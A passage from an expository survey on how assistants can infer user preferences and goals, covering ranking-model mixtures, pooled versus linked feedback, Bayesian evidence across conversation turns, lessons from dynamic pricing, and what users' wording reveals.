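Statisticians call a population made up of several types, each with its own reward function, a *mixture* of ranking models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze". An example from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, shows one reason. Two populations each consist of two equal groups, and everyone ranks four responses without error:

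| | Half of the users | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both populations, everyone prefers advice to a draft. Half prefer advice on signing the contract, and the other half prefer advice on negotiating. Preferences are also evenly split between a draft acceptance and a draft counter-offer. Comparing any two responses therefore gives the same results for both populations.

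Only rankings of all four responses can tell the two populations apart, because any ranking of three is equally common in both. For example, half the users in each population rank A, C and D in that order, and the other half rank them A, D, C. The groups that give these two rankings are swapped in population 2, but the totals are the same.

Two ordinary comparisons are enough to tell the two populations apart if the same person answers both. Each user chooses between A and B and between C and D, and their two answers are kept together. Everyone who picks A also picks C in population 1, but picks D in population 2.

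This is the information an assistant needs to make use of a conversation. Suppose a user has just chosen the advice on signing and now wants a draft. In population 1 the assistant should write the acceptance, and in population 2 the counter-offer. The conversation history contains the user's first choice, but an assistant trained only on pooled comparisons has no evidence of what that choice predicts. (Some reward models take a user's history as an input, and they need linked answers to learn from.)

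Li and colleagues also give a general bound. With k user types and rankings of m responses, there are two different mixtures that produce every ranking with the same probability whenever m ≤ 2k − 1. Identifying a mixture of two types therefore requires rankings of at least four responses. The bound comes from Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, who also prove that four are enough for two types. They consider types that give one response its own score and score all the others equally. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the position of that one response, so a list of m numbers describes each type. When m ≤ 2k − 1, the lists for 2k types cannot all be independent, so some weighted combination of them sums to zero. Zhao and colleagues choose the scores so that half the weights are positive and half are negative. The types with positive weights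 form one mixture, and those with negative weights form another that produces the same rankings with the same probabilities.

This bound does not contradict the theorem that three responses suffice for any number of types, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Li and colleagues consider one fixed set of responses, and each type may give each response any score. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a linear reward, so a user's weights must account for choices from many different sets of three, and each new set provides more evidence about the same weights. The bound also shows only that some mixtures are indistinguishable, and these may be rare. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that for two user types, pooled two-way comparisons of five or more responses almost always determine both types' scores. The exceptions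 have measure zero, so scores drawn at random would have no chance of being among them.

That result depends on the Bradley-Terry model being exactly right. Suppose users in the example above make Bradley-Terry errors, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from their first choice to their last. A then beats C in 88% of pooled comparisons in population 1 and in 84% in population 2. An observer could use this small difference to tell the two populations apart, but only if they knew precisely how people make mistakes.

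The problem has arisen with real data. Zhao and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which sorted voters into four blocs from their rankings of five candidates. Five candidates are too few for the bound or for Zhao and colleagues' separate guarantee that most mixtures can be recovered, so a different set of blocs might have fitted the votes equally well.

Li and colleagues found something similar with language models. They used a dataset that ranks responses by four criteria, including helpfulness and truthfulness, and tested whether different methods could identify the criterion behind each ranking. Three existing methods that model comparisons between two responses were right about 27% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Their own method, which models whole rankings, was right 70.9% of the time. This method also lengthens each ranking by adding machine-written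 responses to the bottom. Nobody had judged these responses, so they contain no new evidence about what people prefer. Without them, the method kept most of its advantage in predicting rankings.

### Noise, disagreement and non-answers

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what feedback can reveal without assuming any particular kind of error. For a given pair of responses, they score an answer +1 if the person prefers the first, −1 if they prefer the second and 0 if they have no strict preference, perhaps because the two are tied or the person would rather not answer. Each person has an average score, m, over all the times they might be asked. Three quantities then describe the population:

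- μ, the mean of m across people, is the average preference.
- τ, the variance of m across people, is the stable disagreement between them.
- α, the average probability of a 0, measures ties and non-answers.

In most datasets, people must choose one response or the other. Saravanan and colleagues assume that someone with no preference tosses a fair coin, and they prove that anonymous answers then determine only μ. The share of people choosing the first response is (1 + μ)/2, and any τ and α fit the data as long as α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². An even split could come from people who are all equally inconsistent (τ = 0, α = 0), from two opposing groups whose members always choose the same way (τ = 1, α = 0), or from people who have no preference at all (τ = 0, α = 1).

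Other kinds of feedback supply what is missing:

| Feedback | Average preference | Stable disagreement | Ties and non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way choices | Yes | No | No |
| The same, plus repeated answers from one person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous choices with an option to abstain | Yes | No | Yes |
| All of these | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose people in one group choose the first response with probability 0.9, and people in another group of equal size choose it with probability 0.1. Half of all answers favour the first response, so two strangers disagree 50% of the time. One person asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates is always half the stable disagreement, τ. Here the gap is 0.32, so τ is 0.64. Calculating τ directly gives the same value, because m is 0.8 in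 one group and −0.8 in the other, and the variance of those values is 0.64. If everyone were guessing at random, one person asked twice would also give different answers 50% of the time, and the gap would be zero.

Repeated answers cannot show whether people sometimes choose by mistake or sometimes have no preference. The people in these groups might never make mistakes. They might prefer their group's usual response 80% of the time and toss a coin the other 20%, when they have no preference. They would still choose the usual response with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so all the figures in the example would stay the same. An option to abstain would reveal the difference, because these people would use it 20% of the time. The abstentions alone would not show whether people abstained because the two responses served their goals equally well or because they had no settled preference.

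The calculation for repeated answers assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their usual tendency. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make the disagreement look more stable than it is. Spacing the questions out should help, but it also gives people time to change their minds.

If disagreement is only noise, engineers can average it out. If it is stable, they have a reason to personalise. If it comes from non-answers, the assistant may need to ask the user something. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three situations with the same pooled choices. A rule that used only those choices picked the right course about as often as chance. Only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three situations.

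### Training one assistant for several user types

Engineers may want a single assistant for everyone, perhaps because it cannot tell users apart or because answers to questions of fact or safety should not depend on who is asking. Shirali and colleagues argue that such an assistant should maximise the average reward across users. Adding a constant to all the rewards of one type of user changes none of that type's choices, so comparisons between responses cannot reveal the constant. However, the constant can change which type looks worst off, and so can affect a rule that favours the worst-off type. It raises the average reward of every response equally, so ranking responses by their average gives the same order. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, only weighted averages have this property. They regard the choice of weights as a social question and accept that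 a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Pooled comparisons do not determine the average reward, so the training data must also show which answers came from the same person. Two answers from each person are enough to estimate how much reward differences vary across users, and Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct the training. The result is closer to the average reward but still approximate.

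The average reward difference between two responses can be recovered exactly if every user type judges every pair of responses. Suppose one type prefers the first response by 3 and another prefers the second by 1, so the average difference is 1 in favor of the first. Both types choose the first response in 26% of cases and the second in 3.5%. The ratio of the unrounded figures is 7.4, or e², and the exponent 2 is the sum of the two reward differences, 3 and −1. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the correct average of 1, whereas the estimate from pooled data would have been 0.45.

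However, this method discards the other 71% of cases, in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the assistant directly on the comparisons must discard such cases to reach the right answer. Engineers can keep these cases by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this takes more resources. In an experiment with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts, a reward model trained on pooled answers agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous answers.

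Aiyer and Shao work out how many times each person would have to answer the same question. If p is the probability that a person prefers the first response, the Bradley-Terry model implies that their reward difference is

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The term pᵏ is the chance that k answers from the same person all favour the first response, so d answers per person are enough to estimate the first d terms. One answer each gives only the first term, which is the pooled share in another form. The error from leaving out the later terms shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward that the engineers want to detect, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. Even so, few people would willingly compare the same two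 contract replies a dozen times, or answer independently each time if they did.

Another approach is to keep the data anonymous and make stronger assumptions. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, change the penalty used in training and prove that, under assumptions they describe as mild, the result recovers the order of the average rewards. In simulations, this change reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. The impossibility proofs show that no such method can work for every population, so the method's value depends on whether the users fit its assumptions, which cannot be determined from pooled data alone.

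### What linked answers leave open

Links between a person's answers can show how much users differ and which preferences go together, but not what any user is trying to achieve. Saravanan and colleagues caution that stable disagreement may reflect lasting differences in values, but may equally come from people applying different standards or interpreting the task differently. The figure of 0.64 would be the same whichever explanation was correct.

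Suppose the linked answers reveal a group of contract users who prefer the advice on signing to the advice on negotiating, and the draft acceptance to the counter-offer. They may want to accept the contract (goal A), or they may want to negotiate but be short of time and have picked the shorter text in each pair. Both explanations fit all their answers, so repeating the same questions would not help. Asking the users to choose between a long acceptance and a short counter-offer would show whether they were choosing by length or by content.

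## When does conversation history single out one goal?

Unlike pooled feedback, a conversation links reactions from the same user, so the assistant can combine evidence across turns. A few ambiguous reactions may together be enough to identify the goal, but the assistant's replies determine what those reactions can show.

### Adding up the evidence

The odds of goal A against goal B are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. By Bayes' rule, whatever the user does on a turn multiplies these odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two goals. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

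log odds after T turns = log odds at the start + Σ log [P(uₜ | A, hₜ) / P(uₜ | B, hₜ)]

The sum runs over the turns t = 1 to T, where uₜ is what the user did on turn t and hₜ is everything said before that, including the assistant's latest reply. The assistant's replies add no terms of their own because it chooses them without seeing the goal, so each reply is equally likely under A and B.

With natural logarithms, the unit of this sum is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the contract example, approval of the signing reply adds log(0.9/0.3) = 1.099 nats in favour of A, and disapproval subtracts log(0.7/0.1) = 1.946. A user with goal A approves nine times in ten, so the average gain per turn is

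0.9 × 1.099 − 0.1 × 1.946 = 0.79

If the user has goal A, five independent reactions add a total of 3.97 nats, on average, to the log odds for A. If the goals started out equally likely, that brings the odds to about 53 to 1, or a probability of 98% for A. If the user has goal B, the log odds move toward B by an average of 1.03 nats per turn. Approval of the summary adds log(0.9/0.9) = 0 nats because it is equally likely under either goal.

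Individual conversations vary around this average:

| Approvals of five signing replies | Probability if the user has goal A | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 243 to 1 for A |
| 4 | 33% | 12 to 1 for A |
| 3 | 7% | 1.8 to 1 for B |
| 2 or fewer | 1% | at least 38 to 1 for B |

When a user has goal A, the assistant favours goal B after five turns in about one conversation in twelve. This becomes rarer with more turns.

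The average gain per turn is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two goals' predictions are. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, use it to study a seller who has two theories of demand and learns from whether each customer buys. They show that if the two probabilities of a "yes" differ by d, the average gain is at least 2d². For the signing reply, d is 0.6, so the average gain is at least 0.72 nats. Halving the difference cuts this lower bound to a quarter, so the assistant may need four times as many turns. They also prove that if the two theories' purchase probabilities differ by at least some fixed amount at every price, the expected probability the seller assigns to the wrong theory falls exponentially with the number of customers.

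### How the sum can mislead

The evidence summed over a conversation leads to the user's true goal if that goal stays the same, the assistant is considering it, and the assistant is right about how users with each goal react. There must also be enough turns on which users with different goals would react differently.

If the goal changes, evidence for the old goal stays in the sum. Ten reactions from a user with goal A add about 7.9 nats. If the user then decides to negotiate (goal B), each new reaction subtracts 1.03 nats on average, so the assistant needs about eight before it favours B. A longer history under goal A makes the delay longer. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) instead treats the user's intent as a hidden state that can change between turns.

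If the user's real goal isn't among the candidates, the assistant can become confident in a wrong one. Suppose a user has already signed the contract and wants to get out of it, and such users approve the signing reply 60% of the time. Each reaction then moves the log odds towards B by 0.12 nats on average. After 40 turns the odds are about 120 to 1 for B, although the user has neither goal. Bayes' rule favours the candidate with the least inaccurate predictions, and the posterior doesn't show whether any candidate fits. The assistant could detect the problem by comparing predictions with results, since users with goal B should approve only 30% of the time.

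The dialogue agent in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) offers the user a set of options and then discards every candidate goal that contradicts the answer. This narrows the list quickly, but if the agent misreads an answer, it may discard the true goal. Later answers can't bring that goal back, because under Bayes' rule a candidate with probability zero stays at zero.

Wang, Nascimento and Powell (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets*, study freight brokers, who quote a price for a load and see whether the shipper and the carrier accept. Their proofs use a fixed list of candidates for the model of acceptance. But the model in their application has around 400 dimensions, and they thought it naive to assume that a short list would contain the truth. Their program therefore replaces the list from time to time by fitting new candidates to random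 resamples of the past data. An assistant could likewise generate new guesses about the user's goal when the old ones predict badly.

Wrong assumptions about how users react are similarly harmful, and their effects accumulate over a conversation. If polite users with goal B approve the signing reply 80% of the time but the assistant assumes 30%, each reaction adds an average of 0.49 nats of evidence for A. After ten turns, the odds favour A, the wrong goal, by about 130 to 1. In this example, the assistant eventually becomes certain of A whenever users with goal B approve more than 64% of the time.

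The assistant can also count the same evidence more than once. Some users decide after one good reply that the assistant is reliable, and approve everything from then on. Five approvals from such a user provide no more evidence than one, so the odds should be 3 to 1, but an assistant that treats the approvals as independent will put the odds at 243 to 1. The formula can account for this because each probability depends on the earlier turns, but the assistant has to know how much the earlier turns affect each approval.

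Even if the assistant has all the probabilities right, the conversation may be too short to single out one goal. Suppose the assistant knows that users with goal A approve the signing reply 90% of the time and users with goal B approve it 80% of the time. Each reaction from a user with goal A then adds an average of 0.037 nats of evidence for A, so reaching odds of 50 to 1 would take about 107 reactions.

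### Recovering a hidden context from short sequences

A changing goal is less of a problem if it changes in a regular way. In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) consider a hidden context that varies over time and affects what happens or what earns reward, such as the wind acting on a simulated robot. The observer sees only the robot's situations and actions. They prove that the posterior over the context at a given moment is identifiable from four consecutive observations: two from before that moment, one from the moment itself and one from after it. The observer doesn't need the whole record, or the data from several environments that the results on inverse reinforcement learning relied on.

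The proof makes three assumptions. First, what happens next must depend only on the current step, although Feng and colleagues say they can relax this. Second, the observations must vary enough for different contexts to produce different distributions of later observations. Third, changing the previous event must multiply the odds of one current event over another by a different factor in each context.

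In the contract example, the previous event is the assistant's reply, either the summary or the signing reply, and the current event is approval or disapproval. Under A, the odds of approval are 9 to 1 after both replies, so the ratio is 1. Under B, they are 9 to 1 after the summary and 3 to 7 after the signing reply, so the ratio is 21. The ratios differ, as the assumption requires. They would be equal for two groups of users if the only difference was that one group was harder to please, with odds of approval lower by the same factor after every reply. The assumption also fails if the assistant gives only summaries, because A and B then produce the same reactions.

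Even when this theorem applies, four turns may not reveal a user's goal. The observer needs unlimited sequences of this kind to learn how contexts and observations are related, and even then the posterior after one short sequence may be spread over several contexts. The observer can also recover the contexts only up to an invertible relabelling. An assistant might discover that its users are in one of two states, and which state this user is probably in, without knowing that one of them means "wants to negotiate". It could still predict which reply the user will approve. Feng and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated robots in changing wind. Conversations may fit those assumptions less well, because a user's goal can depend on something said long before.

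### A seller who stops learning

Economists have known since the 1970s that someone who learns from the results of their own choices may stop learning too early, a problem called *incomplete learning*. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao, 2012) traces the idea to Michael Rothschild, who showed in 1974 that a seller choosing from a few fixed prices may never discover the best one, even with an optimal strategy. Andrew McLennan later showed that the same can happen when the seller can choose any price in a range.

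Harrison and colleagues give an example with two theories of demand. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the steep theory and 0.8 − 0.3p under the flat theory. The best price is 0.78 if the steep theory is true and 1.33 if the flat one is. A price of 1 is *uninformative* because both theories predict that half the customers will buy. A sale at that price does not change the seller's beliefs, just as approval of the summary does not change the assistant's.

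A *myopic* seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If this seller gives the flat theory a probability of 0.67, that price is exactly 1. The seller learns nothing from the next customer's decision at that price, so the seller keeps charging 1 forever.

A seller can get stuck at 0.67 even after starting from a different belief. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with straight demand lines like these, the seller's belief can approach 0.67 but never cross it. A seller who starts at 0.5 therefore ends at either 0, having learned that the steep theory is true, or 0.67. A Bayesian's expected future belief always equals the present one, so the probability of ending at 0.67 is 0.5/0.67, or 75%. This means the seller finds out half the time if the steep theory is true, and never if the flat theory is true.

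The stuck seller earns 6% less than the best possible revenue if the flat theory is true, and 8% less if the steep theory is true. This loss recurs with every customer. In simulations that started at 0.5, the total loss after 500 customers equaled the revenue from about 27 customers.

A little deliberate experimentation solves the problem. When Harrison and colleagues banned all prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one, the total loss levelled off at about 7 customers' revenue. They also tried a rule that charges an experimental price only when the seller's belief is close to 0.67. With the best settings, this rule lost about 4 customers' revenue over 2,000 customers.

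Harrison and colleagues also prove that the seller's beliefs converge under any pricing policy, though not necessarily to the truth. An assistant therefore cannot treat a stable posterior as a sign that it has identified the user's goal.

### Committing and hedging

The uninformative price in this example is a compromise between the two best prices. Myopic sellers do not get stuck when a compromise price is unattractive. In another example from Harrison and colleagues, where demand is curved, the best price for the next customer jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief passes 0.54. The seller therefore skips the uninformative price of 0.95 and learns the truth quickly.

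Tehrani and colleagues turn this into a simple policy. The seller keeps a running sum of log ratios, like the one for goals A and B, and charges the best price under whichever theory the sum currently favors. This requires no prior probabilities. If the theories make different predictions at each of these best prices, the total loss stays bounded however many customers arrive. The result extends to more than two theories.

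The equivalent for an assistant would be to tailor its reply to the leading goal. Users with different goals would react differently to the signing reply, and likewise to the negotiating plan, so the assistant would soon discover a mistake. A hedged reply, with some advice on signing and some on negotiating, may please both kinds of user moderately. If 75% of users approve of it whichever goal they have, it does better than either tailored reply, which has an expected approval rate of 60% when the goals are equally likely. But the assistant learns nothing about a user's goal from the response to the hedged reply, because approval is equally likely under both goals.

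### Learning with many possible theories

With only two theories, the seller can identify the uninformative price and avoid it. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study a learner who considers every straight line as a possible theory. On each turn the learner chooses an action x and observes y = α + βx plus random noise, without knowing α or β. The learner has a correct model and updates by Bayes' rule.

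In their pricing example, x is the price and y is demand. If true demand is 1 − x and costs are zero, the best price is 0.5. A seller who believes that demand is 1.2 − 1.5x will charge 0.4 and expect demand of 0.6. True demand at that price is also 0.6, so the results match the seller's expectations on average and give no evidence that the belief is wrong. Infinitely many other wrong beliefs have the same property.

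Random noise keeps changing this seller's estimates and therefore the price, and observations at different prices reveal the slope. But Kaji and colleagues show that these price changes are usually too small for the seller to learn the slope accurately. The information gained about the slope is roughly the square of the gap between the current price and the average past price. A small gap yields little information, so the slope estimate and the next price change little. The gap changes by a random factor that averages about 1, but it can still shrink over time. For example, a gap that grows by half on one turn and shrinks by half on the next ends up 25% smaller. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gaps shrink fast enough to keep the total information finite.

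The result applies to any rule under which the action changes smoothly with beliefs and responds to those changes in the estimated slope that the current action cannot test. For almost every true line that meets these conditions, the learner ends with the wrong slope with probability one. The conditions hold for myopic sellers and for automated systems that maximise each period's payoff. They fail for some other rules. For instance, a learner who keeps adjusting the action to bring the outcome to a fixed target may learn the slope.

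Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertisers who all started with the same belief, centred on the truth, and differed only in luck. After 5,000 periods, their estimates had practically stopped changing and lay along a curve of wrong beliefs. 56% of the advertisers overestimated their baseline sales and 44% underestimated them.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) considers a learner who plans ahead and experiments whenever the future benefit justifies the payoff lost now. This learner discounts the future, so a payoff next period counts for less than the same payoff now. In the paper's pricing example, the optimal strategy still leads to the wrong slope with probability one, for every discount factor below one, however close to one. The seller can predict this at the start but has no better strategy. As beliefs become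 more precise, the benefit of another experiment shrinks, and the optimal amount of experimentation falls too quickly to reveal the exact slope.

Only a seller with unlimited patience, who cares about the long-run average payoff, can learn the exact slope without lowering that payoff. Such a seller can keep experimenting forever, as long as the cost of the experiments becomes a negligible share of the total payoff. The theorem is therefore compatible with the cheap remedies for the two-theory seller, which Harrison and colleagues judged by total revenue without discounting.

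The theorem is less alarming for an assistant than it sounds, because it concerns the exact value of a continuous quantity, and an assistant often needs only to tell A from B. Even a seller may come close to the right value or lose little by missing it. Charging 0.4 instead of 0.5, for example, loses 4% of the available profit. But the seller faces the same decision every time, whereas the assistant's user may later make a request for which a wrong guess matters much more.

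### What a probing reply is worth

Whether the assistant should give up some approval now to learn the user's goal depends on what comes later. Suppose it sees the user's reaction to the present reply but not to any later one. Suppose also that every later reply must be tailored to one goal, such as a draft acceptance or a draft counter-offer, and that users approve a tailored reply with probability 0.9 if it fits their goal and 0.3 if it doesn't.

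If the assistant gives the summary now, it can expect approval with probability 0.9 on this turn and 0.6 on each later turn. The signing reply lowers the first figure to 0.6, so probing costs 0.3. In return, the user's reaction tells the assistant which draft to write:

- The user approves with probability 0.6. The probability of A rises to 0.75, and the assistant writes acceptances, which the user approves with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.
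- The user disapproves with probability 0.4. The probability of B rises to 0.875, and the assistant writes counter-offers, which the user approves with probability 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.825.

The average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.825 = 0.78, a gain of 0.18 on each later turn. Overall, probing loses 0.12 with one later turn, but gains 0.06 with two and 0.60 with five. Probing also produces a net gain with only one later turn if that reply matters at least twice as much to the user as the present one.

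Wang and colleagues give freight brokers a rule of the same form. The broker chooses the price that maximizes the expected revenue from the present load plus the value of the information from that price multiplied by the number of loads still to come. For the contract assistant with n later turns, the totals are 0.9 for the summary and 0.6 + 0.18n for the signing reply. Wang and colleagues prove that the value of the information from a price is never negative, and is zero when the theories make the same prediction for that price. Even with this rule, the broker can settle on an uninformative price if prices can vary continuously and all the loads are alike.

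Information is also useless if it can't change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant already gives A a probability of 0.9. Even if the user disapproves of the signing reply, the probability falls only to 0.56, and an acceptance is still the better draft. The assistant will write the same thing whatever the reaction, so it has no reason to probe.

The case for probing depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant doesn't see later reactions. If it does see them, the first draft provides the same evidence as the signing reply would have. Probing early then puts the assistant one reaction ahead on every later turn. Over the whole conversation, this is equivalent to replacing one uninformed turn, worth 0.6, with one well-informed turn, worth less than 0.9. The total gain is always below 0.3, which is never enough to make up for the value lost by probing. It would be better to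 give the summary and learn from the drafts.

This changes if the assistant cannot undo its first mistake, or if the user abandons the conversation after a bad draft.

### Where replies differ from prices

The assistant and the seller both learn only from actions for which their candidate theories predict different results, and the most attractive action may not be one of these. The seller loses profit on every customer by charging an uninformative price, while the assistant loses nothing by giving the summary until the user asks for something else.

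Variety in what users ask for can help single out one goal. Two demand theories that agree about a price for one route will probably disagree about the same price for another. Wang and colleagues prove that when loads vary at random in this way, their rule eventually identifies the true theory, provided it is one of the candidates. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) shows that under a condition on the variety of situations, a decision maker with two options can learn as well as possible in the long run without deliberately experimenting. It also proposes a method that starts without experiments, tests whether it is still learning, and begins to experiment if it is not. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that outside data or natural variation could change their conclusions.

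An assistant also often has fewer observations than a seller. A seller may have thousands of customers who share one demand curve, whereas many conversations end after a few turns. How much the assistant learns from the first few reactions therefore matters more than what happens in the long run.

The most important difference is that users talk, while a customer only buys or walks away. A user who approves the summary may add that the deadline is Friday, or ask what the other side would accept. The assistant can also ask about the goal directly. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines actions and dialogue to infer what a person wants from a robot, and compares this with methods that use only one of the two.

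A user's unprompted remarks count toward the sum in the same way as approval, so the summary can be informative even though approval of it is not. Suppose that after reading the summary, 40% of users with goal B ask what the other side would accept, but only 2% of users with goal A do. Asking this question multiplies the odds of B by 20, which is about 3 nats, or roughly as much evidence as three reactions to the signing reply. Not asking is weaker evidence for A, worth log(0.98/0.60) = 0.49 nats.

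Even so, the assistant's replies influence what users volunteer. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models users who begin with a vague aim and make it more specific during the conversation. These users may recognise a more specific wish when the assistant asks about it or produces something that satisfies it. Someone who has seen only summaries of the clause may not yet realise that they could ask for different terms, and so will not mention it.

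## What does a user's wording reveal that a choice does not?

Suppose a traveller looks at three flights and asks an assistant for "the JetBlue flight". It costs $400, while the other two, with Delta and Southwest, cost $150 each. This choice fits someone who likes JetBlue, but it also fits someone who likes expensive flights, perhaps because costly tickets are easier to change. The wording suggests that the traveller likes JetBlue, because they could have asked for "the expensive flight" instead.

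In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) give a similar example, in which a traveller asks for a JetBlue flight that happens to be expensive. They point out that the request doesn't show how the traveller feels about price. The traveller may prefer cheap flights but care more about flying JetBlue. An observer who saw only the booking might take the high price as evidence that the traveller prefers expensive flights.

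### A speaker with two aims

Lin and colleagues assume that people choose their words both to get the assistant to pick the right flight now and to tell it what they like so that it can choose well later. Their method models how a speaker with given tastes would talk, then uses Bayes' rule to infer a speaker's tastes from their words.

The traveller's goal is a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature of a flight, such as its price or airline. A flight's reward is the weighted sum of its features. If u is what the traveller says and M is the set of flights on offer, the speaker model is

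P(u | θ, M) = α P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ)

P_reward is the probability that someone with these weights would use these words to describe their tastes, whatever flights were on offer. P_action is the probability that they would use the words to point to the flight they want:

P_action(u | θ, M) = Σ P_refer(u | f, M) P_opt(f | θ, M)

The sum runs over the flights f. P_opt is the probability that f is the flight the speaker wants, and P_refer is higher for words that would lead a listener to pick f. The listener then computes

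P(θ | u, M) ∝ P(u | θ, M) P(θ)

for every possible θ and scales the results so that they add up to one. This posterior becomes the prior for the traveller's next request.

To see how this works, suppose that J and E are equally likely at first and that travellers only ever say "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". Both kinds of traveller want the $400 flight, and either phrase identifies it, so P_action is 0.5 under both goals. Suppose also that, when describing their tastes, travellers with goal J say "JetBlue" with probability 0.9 and those with goal E with probability 0.1. If α is 0.5, then

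P("the JetBlue flight" | J) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

P("the JetBlue flight" | E) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3

and the probability of J rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

The mixing weight α measures how short-sighted the speaker is. If α is 1, the words only identify a flight, so the listener learns no more than the choice would show, and the probability of J stays at 0.5. If α is 0, the words only describe the traveller's tastes, and the probability of J rises to 0.9.

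### Six rounds of flight booking

Lin and colleagues tested the model on FlightPref, a game they designed for pairs of human players. One player, the user, saw a reward function that was hidden from the other, the assistant. It had eight weights, each drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The assistant had to book flights that the user would like. In the first of six rounds, both saw three flights and the user described the best one. In each later round they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20, so the assistant had a reason to learn the user's tastes early.

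The players produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some users identified a flight and revealed little else ("i like the flight that is \$64"). Others tried to list everything they liked and disliked, but even they rarely made clear how they would trade off one feature against another.

The researchers then had their model act as the assistant. After each utterance, it used its estimate of the user's weights to choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, and they counted how often it chose the best one for the user. Guessing would be right a third of the time. A model that used only the flight the user seemed to want (α = 1) was right 52.8% of the time. One that used only the description (α = 0) reached 57.8%, and the combined model (α = 0.5) reached 59.1%, about the same accuracy as from knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest. Considering what else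 the user might have said also helped. Two versions that skipped this step and inferred the weights directly from the words reached only about 53%.

Early in the conversation, users' descriptions were more useful than their choices, because people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. Choices contributed later, because people tend to repeat the same features in their descriptions, whereas each new choice of flight is evidence about all eight features. The combined model beat the choice-only model after any number of utterances, but its advantage over the description-only model was statistically significant only after five or more, and fewer than 50 test cases had that many.

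These figures probably overstate what the model would learn from typical users, because Lin and colleagues tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games. But the users never clicked on a flight, so the model had to work out their choices from their words, and it identified the right flight only 74% of the time. A real booking site would record the choice, which would make the evidence from choices stronger.

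### Instructions and descriptions

Setting α to 0.5 for every utterance treats all users as equally short-sighted. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy would rise to 62.9% if they could switch to whichever of the two simpler models worked better in each round. In practice, the listener has to infer which kind of remark the user is making. A user who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may be fond of JetBlue, or may mention the airline only to specify which cheap flight they mean.

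How far ahead the user is thinking affects what they say. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value depended on features such as colour and spots. For each tourist, the guide could choose an instruction from a menu ("take the spotted red one") or a description of one feature's value ("blue is worth −2"). Some tourists would visit only the patch the guide could see, while others would go on to one or three more.

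If a tourist will visit H patches, a helpful guide should choose the words that maximise

(1/H) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in an unknown patch

With one patch, only the visible mushrooms matter, and an instruction is the safest choice. A description is more useful with more patches, because "take the spotted red one" doesn't help in a patch without spotted red mushrooms.

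The participants behaved roughly as this formula predicts. Of the 99 guides whose data the researchers kept, 96 used both instructions and descriptions, and guides favoured instructions only for tourists with a single patch to visit. A listener can therefore judge how widely a remark applies by whether it is an instruction or a description. Sumers and colleagues compared simulated listeners by the average reward they would earn in new patches. One that took the words literally earned 0.79, two that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred the number from the guide's words earned 0.94. A listener that knew the true number earned slightly less, 0.93, apparently because the guides did not follow the theory exactly.

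The contract assistant can use the same distinction. An instruction such as "Make the second paragraph firmer" is about one draft, while a description such as "I don't want to lose this client" should affect every later draft as well.

### Users who teach

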